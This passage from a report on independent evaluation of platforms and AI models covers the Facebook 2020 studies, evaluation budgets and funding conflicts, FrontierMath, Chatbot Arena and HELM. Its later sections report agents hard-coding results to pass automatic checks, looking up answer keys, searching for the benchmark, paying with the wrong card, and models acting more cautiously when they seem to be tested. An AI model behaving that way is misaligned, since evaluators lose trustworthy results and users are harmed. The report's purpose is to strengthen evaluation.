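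The other episode concerned the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them first. The academics agreed, and they had good reasons to, since experiments are quicker to analyze and easier to place in a top journal. As a result, the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's minds. A broader paper on what information circulated on the platform had to wait, even though its lead author was an assistant professor who needed it for tenure. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, then made claims about the results that both Wagner and *Science* thought went too far. Meta had wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back when the two academics leading the project objected.

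Wagner went further in the commentary that accompanied the papers, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, and wrote that independence by permission "is not independent at all." That seems too strong. The academics chose their methods and wrote their own conclusions, which is one of the three parts of independence that Adan and colleagues describe. They lacked the other two, since they couldn't repeat the work without Meta and had no assurance of another project. A week before the 2024 election, US senator Markey (2024) wrote to Meta asking why it had not launched a similar project that year.

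### The emergency changes

A year after the feed experiment was published, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the 2020 election, some of them to push down untrustworthy news. The experiment's paper hadn't reported these changes. They mattered because the experiment compared the chronological feed with the algorithm, which Meta had altered partway through.

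Bagchi and colleagues measured the effect with the Social Science One dataset, so data from the first partnership helped outsiders check the second. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook was about 24% lower from election day until early March 2021 than at other times. Meta supplied the dataset but had no part in the critique.

The original paper reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and began on November 3, a little under halfway through the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 32%. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. It could be too small if the changes coincided with a surge of false claims about the election, which may have hidden some of their effect.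 On these figures, the ordinary algorithm probably showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but by less than the paper implied.

Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. They said their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the changes. Wagner recalled in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. *Science* published an editorial about the problem but decided the paper needed no correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

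The critique weakens the finding about what people saw more than the finding about what they believed. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same project, describes an experiment that cut some users' exposure to untrustworthy sources much more sharply, by about 70%. The experiment found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. That makes it less likely that the emergency changes masked a large effect. But the evidence comes from the same election, company and partnership, so it is weaker support than a separate team's replication would be.

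This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no obligation to register changes to its product. AI developers also change their products often, sometimes by adjusting a filter or a hidden instruction without renaming the model. An evaluation agreement should therefore require the developer to report any change that could affect the results, even if the evaluator doesn't ask. The evaluator can also run the same 50 questions every day and look for a sudden shift in the answers.

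### Working without permission

Some researchers avoided partnerships. Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, in which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw on Facebook and why they had been targeted. The researchers chose the question and collected their own data. In August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, saying that the extension collected data without authorization and put users' privacy at risk. The researchers replied, as Ingram recounts, that they avoided collecting names, user IDs and friend lists, and that the volunteers had signed up willingly. Losing their accounts also cut them off from Facebook's ad library, according to Research Live's *Calls for Facebook to make ad targeting data available to researchers*. They had not asked Facebook for permission to do the study, but they still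 needed Facebook accounts and had little legal protection when the company disabled them.

CrowdTangle, a public-post tracking tool that Facebook bought in 2016, was a different case because the company had allowed its use for years. It showed that a research program built on a free tool can end whenever the company loses interest in providing it. Brandon Silverman told a Senate subcommittee that CrowdTangle data had supported hundreds of academic papers (*Testimony of Brandon Silverman*). Meta closed the tool in August 2024 and offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library. Human Rights Watch's *Letter Urging Meta to Maintain CrowdTangle Tool Through Upcoming Elections* (2024) objected that the replacement placed much tighter limits on downloading and keeping data, although all the data was public. The day before the closure, Lofgren (2024), a member of Congress, asked Meta to keep CrowdTangle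 running until the replacement could match it.

Researchers have since found ways to run experiments without the platforms' help. Giglietto's *Platform-independent experiments on social media* summarizes one in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, using a language model to identify hostile political posts. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic side of the 2020 studies, is among those recommending this approach. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports another experiment, run without X's direct involvement, which found that the platform's algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right. This doesn't contradict the 2020 result, because the platform and the period were different. The researchers also suspected that an algorithm has lasting effects on how people use a platform, in which case switching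 it off later might do little. Still, the X finding is a good reason not to treat the results of one partnership as conclusive.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most of the trouble with Facebook arose because only the company had records of what people saw, and those records contained private information. With an AI model, researchers can create new data by asking it questions. A university that wants to know whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice can write the questions itself, without access to anyone's messages. Privacy, which was Facebook's reason for much of the delay and all of the noise added to its data, is therefore a poor reason for a developer to refuse this kind of test. Researchers can also repeat the test as long as the same version of the model remains available, which they could not do with a study of the 2020 election.

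The comparison holds much better for research on how people use AI. To find out how often a chatbot gives bad advice to people who are ill, researchers would need real conversations, which can be more intimate than anything on a Facebook feed. A commission like Social Science One's might be worth the trouble for such data. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, thought that model reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but not necessarily for other kinds. Access to a model's weights raises different concerns, mainly theft and misuse, and adding noise to the data wouldn't help with those.

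The table below adapts the lessons of the platform cases to AI evaluation.

| Failure | Visible sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrive late or incomplete | The company offers a reduced version and no date for the rest | Get a usable sample before hiring staff, and agree on a date after which the university can withdraw and say why |
| Privacy measures blur the answer | Results for small groups swing widely or disappear | Try the planned analysis on made-up data with the same noise before signing |
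| Supplied records have gaps | Totals don't match published figures | Send known prompts in advance and look for them in the logs |
| The product changes during the study | Answers to fixed questions shift suddenly | Test a fixed version, and require a dated list of changes |
| Staff answer only the exact question | A refused request later turns out to have been possible | Ask for a list of the data that exist, and require staff to suggest alternatives when they refuse |
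| The company steers which results appear first | Studies likely to show little harm move to the front | Have the academics publish the order of work before anyone sees results |
| The company overstates the findings | Its press statement goes beyond the papers | Keep a separate press office, and bar company statements before publication |
| Access ends | Accounts close, or a weaker tool replaces a good one | Save all answers, and include a model that the university can download and keep |

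## Paying for an assessment without depending on the developer

The academics in both Facebook partnerships could afford to take no money from the company. Researchers who test AI models can also decline the developer's money, but this is much harder when the test is expensive. A small test may cost a few hundred dollars, while a large one can cost more than $100,000 in model fees alone.

### What an assessment costs

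The invented housing study asks 1,000 questions five times in each of four languages, which makes 20,000 queries per run. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. If a question takes 500 tokens and an answer takes 1,500, counting any reasoning the model writes first, one run uses 10 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens.

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a run costs $1,280. OpenAI's page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $10 and $50, so a run costs $1,600. A run on GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI lists at $2 and $10, costs $320. Three runs on each of the three models cost $9,600 in total. The other rates in the budget below are assumptions, and the budget's total leaves out professors' salaries and the university's overhead.

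| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model queries | Three runs on three models | $9,600 |
| Translation | 3,000 translated questions at $10 each | $30,000 |
| Expert grading | 3,000 answers, two graders each, six minutes per answer at $75 an hour | $45,000 |
| Research engineer | Four months at $12,000 | $48,000 |
| Server and secure storage | One year | $2,000 |
| Total | | $134,600 |

Model fees are only about 7% of this budget, so a developer's free credits would save the team little, and a small grant could replace them. The fees are also the least predictable item, and would rise to about $37,000 if the models used 6,000 tokens per answer. Discounts may reduce them. Anthropic, for example, charged half price for batched queries to an earlier model, Mythos 5.1.

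Testing agents costs much more, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involved writing advanced mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The fees came to $125,606, or about $41 per attempt, compared with 6 cents per query for Fable 5.2 in the housing study. More than half of the money went to 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. Dropping those tasks would save money but make the test much less informative, because they show the limits of what the best models can do.

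A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), a cheaper test in which agents attempt real AI research, costs about $300 in model fees and $360 in computing. But costs multiply when a team repeats a test or adds models. A single pass through a common coding benchmark costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a project may need dozens of passes. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers spent an average of $13 per evaluation on the cheapest benchmark, but they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing test that would have cost about $20,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total cost of the leaderboard's 242 runs at about $46,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs have encouraged the rise of private testing firms, which can afford them but publish only part of what they learn.

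Testing an unreleased or dangerous model adds the cost of security measures such as locked rooms and separate computers. Some experiments need more infrastructure than almost any university has. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat this, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead.

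### Who can withdraw the money, and when

| Source | Who can withdraw it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer payment | The developer | At the end of the contract, or earlier if the contract allows |
| API credits | The developer | When the credits expire or it closes the account |
| Philanthropy | The foundation | Usually at renewal |
| Public grant | The agency or the legislature | At renewal, and sometimes midway |
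| Public computing | The agency, or a company that donates part of it | Usually at the end of the allocation |
| Pooled fund | Its administrator, or the contributors if payment is voluntary | At the end of a project, or when contributions stop |

A team that a developer has already invited to test its models can get funding most easily from that developer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors cash, credits or both, though some decline payment.

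Philanthropic funding can stop abruptly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that revenue at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, so these figures may exaggerate how suddenly the support ended. Redwood kept going by spending its reserves, but few university groups have reserves.

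Public grants aren't fully secure either. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation terminated more than a thousand grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including some for research on misinformation. The foundation also leads the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers computing time and other resources. Public computing works well for models researchers can download, but it can't run a closed model without the developer's cooperation. OpenAI offered the pilot up to $1 million in credits when it began in 2024, so a team that applied to this public program could still receive a developer's credits.

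Grants run out even if nobody withdraws them. Adan and colleagues argue from their African cases that project grants can pay for a good evaluation but are poorly suited to rechecking the model after each update.

### Whether the funder affects the findings

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations*, a preliminary study from 2026, mapped the evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' reports, and some had received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain. The study doesn't show whether the money changed any results, and it leaves out academic studies that no developer cited.

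University researchers have industry ties too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from large technology companies. Four universities is a narrow sample, and much of the money may have paid for work unrelated to testing the companies' products.

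Medicine has better evidence that sponsorship is linked to results. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

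The sponsored studies did no worse on most of the usual checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The difference may therefore come from choices that those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing trial. Part of the difference could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

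A paid AI evaluator could make the same choices, picking an easy benchmark or stopping the search for failures too early, without reporting a false number. But the size of the effect is probably different in AI. Researchers generally have to register drug trials in advance and AI evaluators don't, which could make the bias in AI worse. On the other hand, another team can repeat a test of a public chatbot within weeks, so a biased result is easier to expose. The medical evidence is also weakest on harmful side effects, the closest equivalent to AI safety testing. Only four papers in the review compared findings on harms, and their combined ratio of 1.37 had an interval of 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to establish even the direction of the effect.

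### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI didn't say so at first. In December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved under 2%. Shortly before that presentation, OpenAI let Epoch AI disclose the funding, and Epoch AI added the disclosure to its paper. An online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the funding to wider attention in January 2025.

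Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and every solution except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them didn't know.

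Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and its staff denied doing so. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the group couldn't vouch for the o3 score until it had run its own test on the problems it was setting aside (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI had used a different selection of problems and might have given the model more computing power, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

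The terms seem to have done more damage than the payment. If OpenAI had agreed, Epoch AI could have accepted the money while keeping the solutions private and naming the sponsor from the start. Epoch AI may have had little bargaining power, since it had already approached several other funders. It now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and any data access that comes with it. It also says it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which a list of sponsors wouldn't show.

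### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that a few large developers had an advantage. Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in the month before it released Llama 4. Arena didn't require developers to publish every score, so a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. That inflates ratings because every rating contains random error. If 27 identical models each had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

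Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's user data. Singh and colleagues showed the advantage such data can give by training a model on increasing amounts of it, which raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the organizers had quietly retired 205 models, although the official list of retired models named only 47. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, and academics from Princeton, Stanford and other universities took part.

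LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions. It added that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of contests against an otherwise equal model, and that new votes would gradually remove this advantage. It also objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a model that gains there might not do better with human voters.

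One dispute, over the share of open models, was largely about definitions. Arena put the share at 40.9%, while the study's figure was under 9%. The study's figure covered only fully open-source models, and it rises to 38.6% when models with downloadable weights are included.

The reply makes a good case that the scoring advantage was small, but it is less convincing on secrecy. The operators confirmed that they published results only for models that had become public, so readers could not tell how many versions a developer had tried before getting a score. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, they would mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

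Paying customers didn't cause these problems. The study covers January 2024 to April 2025, and LMArena didn't launch its first commercial product until September 2025. As a university project, Arena already depended on developers for the models visitors wanted to try, and Singh and colleagues suspect that small concessions to the largest developers built up over time.

The company that the organizers formed in 2025 has added a financial conflict of interest, because it ranks models made by its own customers, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June 2026 the company was earning at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Customers pay for what they use, so an unhappy developer could stop paying quickly.

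In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). One of the two lead investors, Khosla Ventures, was also an early backer of OpenAI. The University of California's investment arm had co-led the previous round, so the university system that produced Arena now gains if Arena's customers keep buying. The company has promised to stay neutral, and nobody appears to have shown that a customer bought a better ranking. But outsiders can't check this without seeing the private scores and what each customer pays.

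### Disclosure, refusal and fixed fees

Disclosing ties to a developer takes little effort and would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath. The disclosure should cover cash, credits, investments, ownership of the test and early access to answers, and contributors should hear about all of it before they start work. Readers would still have to guess how much a tie affected the result.

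Refusing the developer's money removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and the housing budget suggests that a university with a modest grant can afford to refuse it for a simple test. For a large agent test, refusing may mean testing fewer models or none. Refusing payment also doesn't secure access to the model.

A fixed fee is a compromise for teams that can't refuse the developer's money. OpenAI says that no payment to an assessor depends on the results, and AEF-1 also sets conditions on contingent pay and recusal, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues would also rule out bonuses for finding more failures, since those would reward exaggeration. But an evaluator with a fixed fee may still be lenient with a developer to win the next contract.

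### A levy that developers don't control

Only changing who chooses the evaluator would deal with that last problem. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they didn't get the top grade. They propose a compulsory fee on developers, paid into a fund with its own administrator. The administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it after each agreed stage of the work. A developer could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

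Even a 0.01% levy on $100 billion of revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough for about 74 projects the size of the housing study. Universities could apply for the part of the fund that Kalkar and colleagues set aside for new methods, or work on replications paid for from a reserve that neither developers nor the original evaluators could block. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, may be the best existing model for academics. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, and two committees assess its projects independently of the sponsors and of each other.

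A voluntary fund would be easier to start than a mandatory one, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in one. But the companies could stop contributing. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board needs further payments from Meta to keep operating.

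Even a compulsory levy would leave the industry some influence. American drug companies pay fees toward the government's review of their products, but Congress has to renew the program every five years, and the regulator negotiates its performance targets with the industry each time. AI developers could use similar negotiations to press for quicker and shallower assessments.

### Foundations and governments have aims too

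Some critics object that replacing developers' money just replaces one agenda with another. A foundation that worries about human extinction will probably pay for tests of bioweapons knowledge before tests of housing advice. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as by industry, and the 2026 map shows concentrated funding, which makes that warning more serious. Some philanthropists also have money in the companies. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have been among the biggest private funders of AI safety research, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led.

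Foundations may well influence which questions get asked, but they have less reason to influence the answers, because most have no product whose sales depend on the result. They may still hope for alarming findings, so an evaluator should write down before the test which results would count as reassuring, and publish the outcome either way.

Governments can interfere more directly, as the canceled grants showed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the law should protect publicly funded evaluators from the companies they assess, and the evaluators would need the same protection from ministers. Until they have it, a university is safer with several funders who disagree with one another, like the eight foundations behind Social Science One.

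## Running public evaluations of many models

A university with its own funding can start by testing models that anyone can buy or download. Academics already do a lot of this work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 183 later sources, most of them from third parties. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

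Safety results for different models are often hard to compare because each team picks its own tests, and scores on different tests don't show which model is safer. *HELM Safety* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018 but that evaluators of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

### How HELM works

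The Stanford center launched Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) in November 2022 as an attempt to give every model the same tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) describes a five-step design that other universities could copy.

A scenario is a use for a model, defined by a task, a subject area and a language. The team first mapped the possible scenarios, then picked 16 core ones and added 26 narrower ones for particular skills and risks, such as disinformation. Starting from this map instead of from available datasets made the gaps easy to see, the biggest being that every scenario was in English.

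*Choosing metrics beyond accuracy.* The team used seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes such as typos, and fairness includes whether it copes with a change of dialect. The team managed to measure 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric. Results could differ a lot between metrics. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but scored only 38.9% when the researchers took its worst result across small changes to the text.

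The team gave every model the same simple instructions, usually with five worked examples, and did not tailor them to any particular model. They ran each test with three different sets of examples to see how much the choice of examples affected the results.

HELM tested 30 models on a common set of 16 core scenarios. Previously, the average model had results on 17.9% of them, or about three, and one Google model and one Anthropic model had no datasets in common in their original papers. HELM raised the average to 96%, or about 15 scenarios. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

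*Publish the raw outputs.* The team released every prompt and answer, so anyone could regrade the answers or check whether a low score came from a badly worded question. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators also publish the circumstances of the test. It scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully each covered various topics. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. A university could cover both topics in a paragraph.

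Even in 2022, the Stanford team could not have evaluated all of the top models through ordinary access alone. Three of the 30 models it tested were closed to the public, including the second and third most accurate.

### From a grid to a ranking

Most readers want to know which model is best, so the team had to combine each model's results into one number. In 2022 it used the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all scenarios. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on accuracy, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. The invented scores below show how the method works.

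| Model | Law | Medicine | Mathematics | Mean score | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 77 | 60 | 73.0 | 0.83 |
| B | 81 | 76 | 90 | 82.3 | 0.67 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 40 | 52.7 | 0.00 |

Each model is compared with two others in three scenarios, which makes six comparisons. Model A beats both in law and medicine but only Model C in mathematics, so it wins five of the six, a win rate of 0.83. Model B wins four. Because the win rate ignores the size of a win, A ranks first even though it leads B by only one point in law and medicine and trails it by 30 in mathematics.

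The ranking also depends on which other models are entered. Suppose a company enters model D, which scores 50 in law, 52 in medicine and 75 in mathematics. A and B now each win seven of nine comparisons and tie for first place. If the company then enters a similar model, E, with scores of 48, 50 and 70, B wins ten of twelve comparisons and A wins nine, so B overtakes A even though neither model's answers have changed. A developer could therefore change its rivals' ranks just by entering more models.

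Later HELM leaderboards, such as the two that Stanford CRFM (2025) released in September and December 2025, report a mean score instead. That makes sense for a leaderboard that keeps growing, because adding other models doesn't change B's mean of 82.3.

Averaging a model's scores treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another. On HELM Long Context, which tests how well models handle very long documents, scores for summarizing novels ranged from 0.11 to 0.18, while scores on one question-answering test ranged from 0.35 to 0.70. Summarizing therefore had little effect on the ranking, and the model that did it best, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, finished eighth. Any single overall score depends on a choice about how to weight the tests, so a university should publish every model's score on each test and check whether the top model changes under another reasonable method.

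### HELM in 2026

HELM grew into a family of leaderboards. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter version for general abilities, and later leaderboards covered safety, medicine, finance and several languages. The 2022 paper had promised a "living benchmark" with continuous updates, but HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the project's documentation (Stanford CRFM, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*). Maintenance mode usually means that maintainers fix faults but add little. The code and old results are still useful, but HELM probably won't keep up with new models. It was active for about three and a half years, which is long for a university project but short for a public reference.

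The last leaderboards also had commercial partners. The Stanford center made HELM Long Context with the luxury goods company LVMH and paid for it through an industrial affiliates program. It made HELM Arabic with Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. The tests already existed and the center published all the answers, so rivals can check the scores. But the team left out any model whose reasoning mode couldn't be switched off. There may have been a good technical reason, but this excluded some possible competitors to a partner's model, and a team with no partner in the ranking should make that kind of decision.

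### Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard

HELM's core design assumes that a model reads a prompt and writes an answer. An agent may instead spend an hour browsing websites and running code, and its success depends partly on its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around the model). The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which a Princeton-led team published in October 2025, extends the grid to agents. The team varied the model, the scaffold and the benchmark, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier results were patchy, as they had been before HELM, and researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

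The team wrote shared software that runs tests on hundreds of rented machines at once, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. They used it to run 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, a little under $2 each. Unexpectedly, letting a model reason for longer did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On one web-browsing test, two combinations of model and scaffold differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 and the other $1,577.

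The agents' logs were at least as informative as their scores. The team used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for particular behavior, and checked some of the flagged cases by hand. On a test of web research, agents found the official answers online in eight cases instead of working them out. Some agents doing science tasks wrote plausible results directly into their code to get past the automatic checks. In a flight-booking test, agents sometimes paid with the wrong credit card. This gets a score of zero, the same as giving up, although it is much worse for the customer.

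Other logs showed that scores could be too low. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On the web research test, an instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold some answers even after it had found the right information. The logs also showed that a ready-made agent supplied with a customer service benchmark contained real test examples, so the team had to throw out the agent's results.

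Checking flagged cases by hand shows how many are false alarms, but not how many cases the tool missed. The team published its logs, so others can look for missed cases without paying to run the agents again.

### Leaked questions and easy questions

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training, so a high score may reflect memory. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web. It can also be deliberate. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained "cheating" models on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios. The questions and answers were public, which makes HELM easy to check but also lets a developer cheat in the same way.

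The clearest sign is a model that does much better on old public questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. The team behind the invented housing study could test for this by keeping a random 200 of its 1,000 questions private and publishing the rest. If a later model scores 90% on the public set and 75% on the private one, something is probably wrong. But testing a hosted model means sending it the private questions, so the developer may then have a copy. The team would need new questions every year or so, and a contract or account setting that stops the developer from training on them. Chatbot Arena has less of this problem because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, its users can ask new questions every day.

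Changing the details of old material is easier but less reliable. One test in HELM Long Context uses novels with the main characters renamed. The Ramsays of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, for example, become the Bronwyns. A model trained on the book could still easily recognize it, because the lighthouse remains in the text.

Saturation is a different problem, in which the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. On a multiple-choice test about novels in HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 answered 97 of 100 questions correctly, so a better model could gain only three more. Evaluators can recognize saturation when scores cluster near the top and the ranking changes from run to run. The usual remedy is to write harder questions, but these cost more, require scarcer experts and may be less relevant to ordinary use. Studying the remaining failures can be more useful. If a model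 gives good housing advice 98% of the time, the team could collect hundreds of examples like the failures and see whether the other 2% are harmless slips or advice that would get someone evicted.

### Prompts and models that don't stay the same

Small changes in how a model is prompted can have large effects on its score. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT model on choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. It scored 79.1% when they presented each ending separately, but 30.2%, which is close to guessing, when they listed the endings together as in an exam. Developers can take advantage of this. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on a set of exam questions. Google used a special prompting method for Gemini Ultra and an ordinary one for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%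 with the special method and 83.7% with the ordinary one.

Using the same prompt for every model prevents this trick, but the test still isn't entirely fair, because different models do best with different prompts. In one of the Stanford experiments, a format that gave Anthropic's model a score of 67.3% reduced BLOOM's from about 60% to 8.5%. A university should therefore try several reasonable formats and publish the range of scores. If two models' ranges overlap, it shouldn't claim that one is better. Today's models follow instructions much better than those of 2022 and are probably less sensitive to format, but the choice of scaffold creates a similar problem for agents. In the Princeton tests, Claude models did better with one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI models with another.

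The model may also change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Resellers that offer many companies' models could also serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. Because of this version drift, two teams can run the same test a month apart and correctly report different results. A university should buy directly from the developer where it can, request a dated version and record the date of every query. It should also repeat a small set of questions throughout the study, as in the platform research, and do the same with a downloaded model. If only the hosted model's answers shift, the university's own software is unlikely to be the cause.

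These checks can show that a model has changed but not why, and they may miss a change that affects only rare questions. Evaluators who use a dated version have to trust the developer not to alter it, and the developer can retire it. A downloaded model avoids both problems, but it may not be the one people use.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. In the Princeton study, the agents that looked up answers online sometimes searched for the benchmark itself, so they had evidently worked out which test they were taking. In a subtler example, models in the Transluce experiment answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. This matters most in safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when tested is more dangerous than its score suggests.

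A university with ordinary access can at least make its tests look less like tests. The housing team could replace multiple-choice questions with messages like those tenants send, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and send them from normal accounts. It could also ask each question in both forms. If a model warns tenants about a legal deadline in 95% of the exam-style questions but only 70% of the realistic ones, it might have recognized the exam, or it might just find messy questions harder. To find out which, the team could add a third version: the same messy message with a statement that it's part of an evaluation. If the warning rate rises again, recognition is the more likely explanation.

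The same result on all three versions is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognized all of them. Its written reasoning might show whether it did, but newer models reveal less in theirs. Finding out may require access to the model's internals.

### Keeping the cost within reach

Teams that can't afford the full test tend to leave out expensive models. The Princeton team left out its most expensive combination, and the Stanford team skipped commercial models in some of its experiments on prompts to save money. As a result, readers may mistake the best model tested for the best model available.

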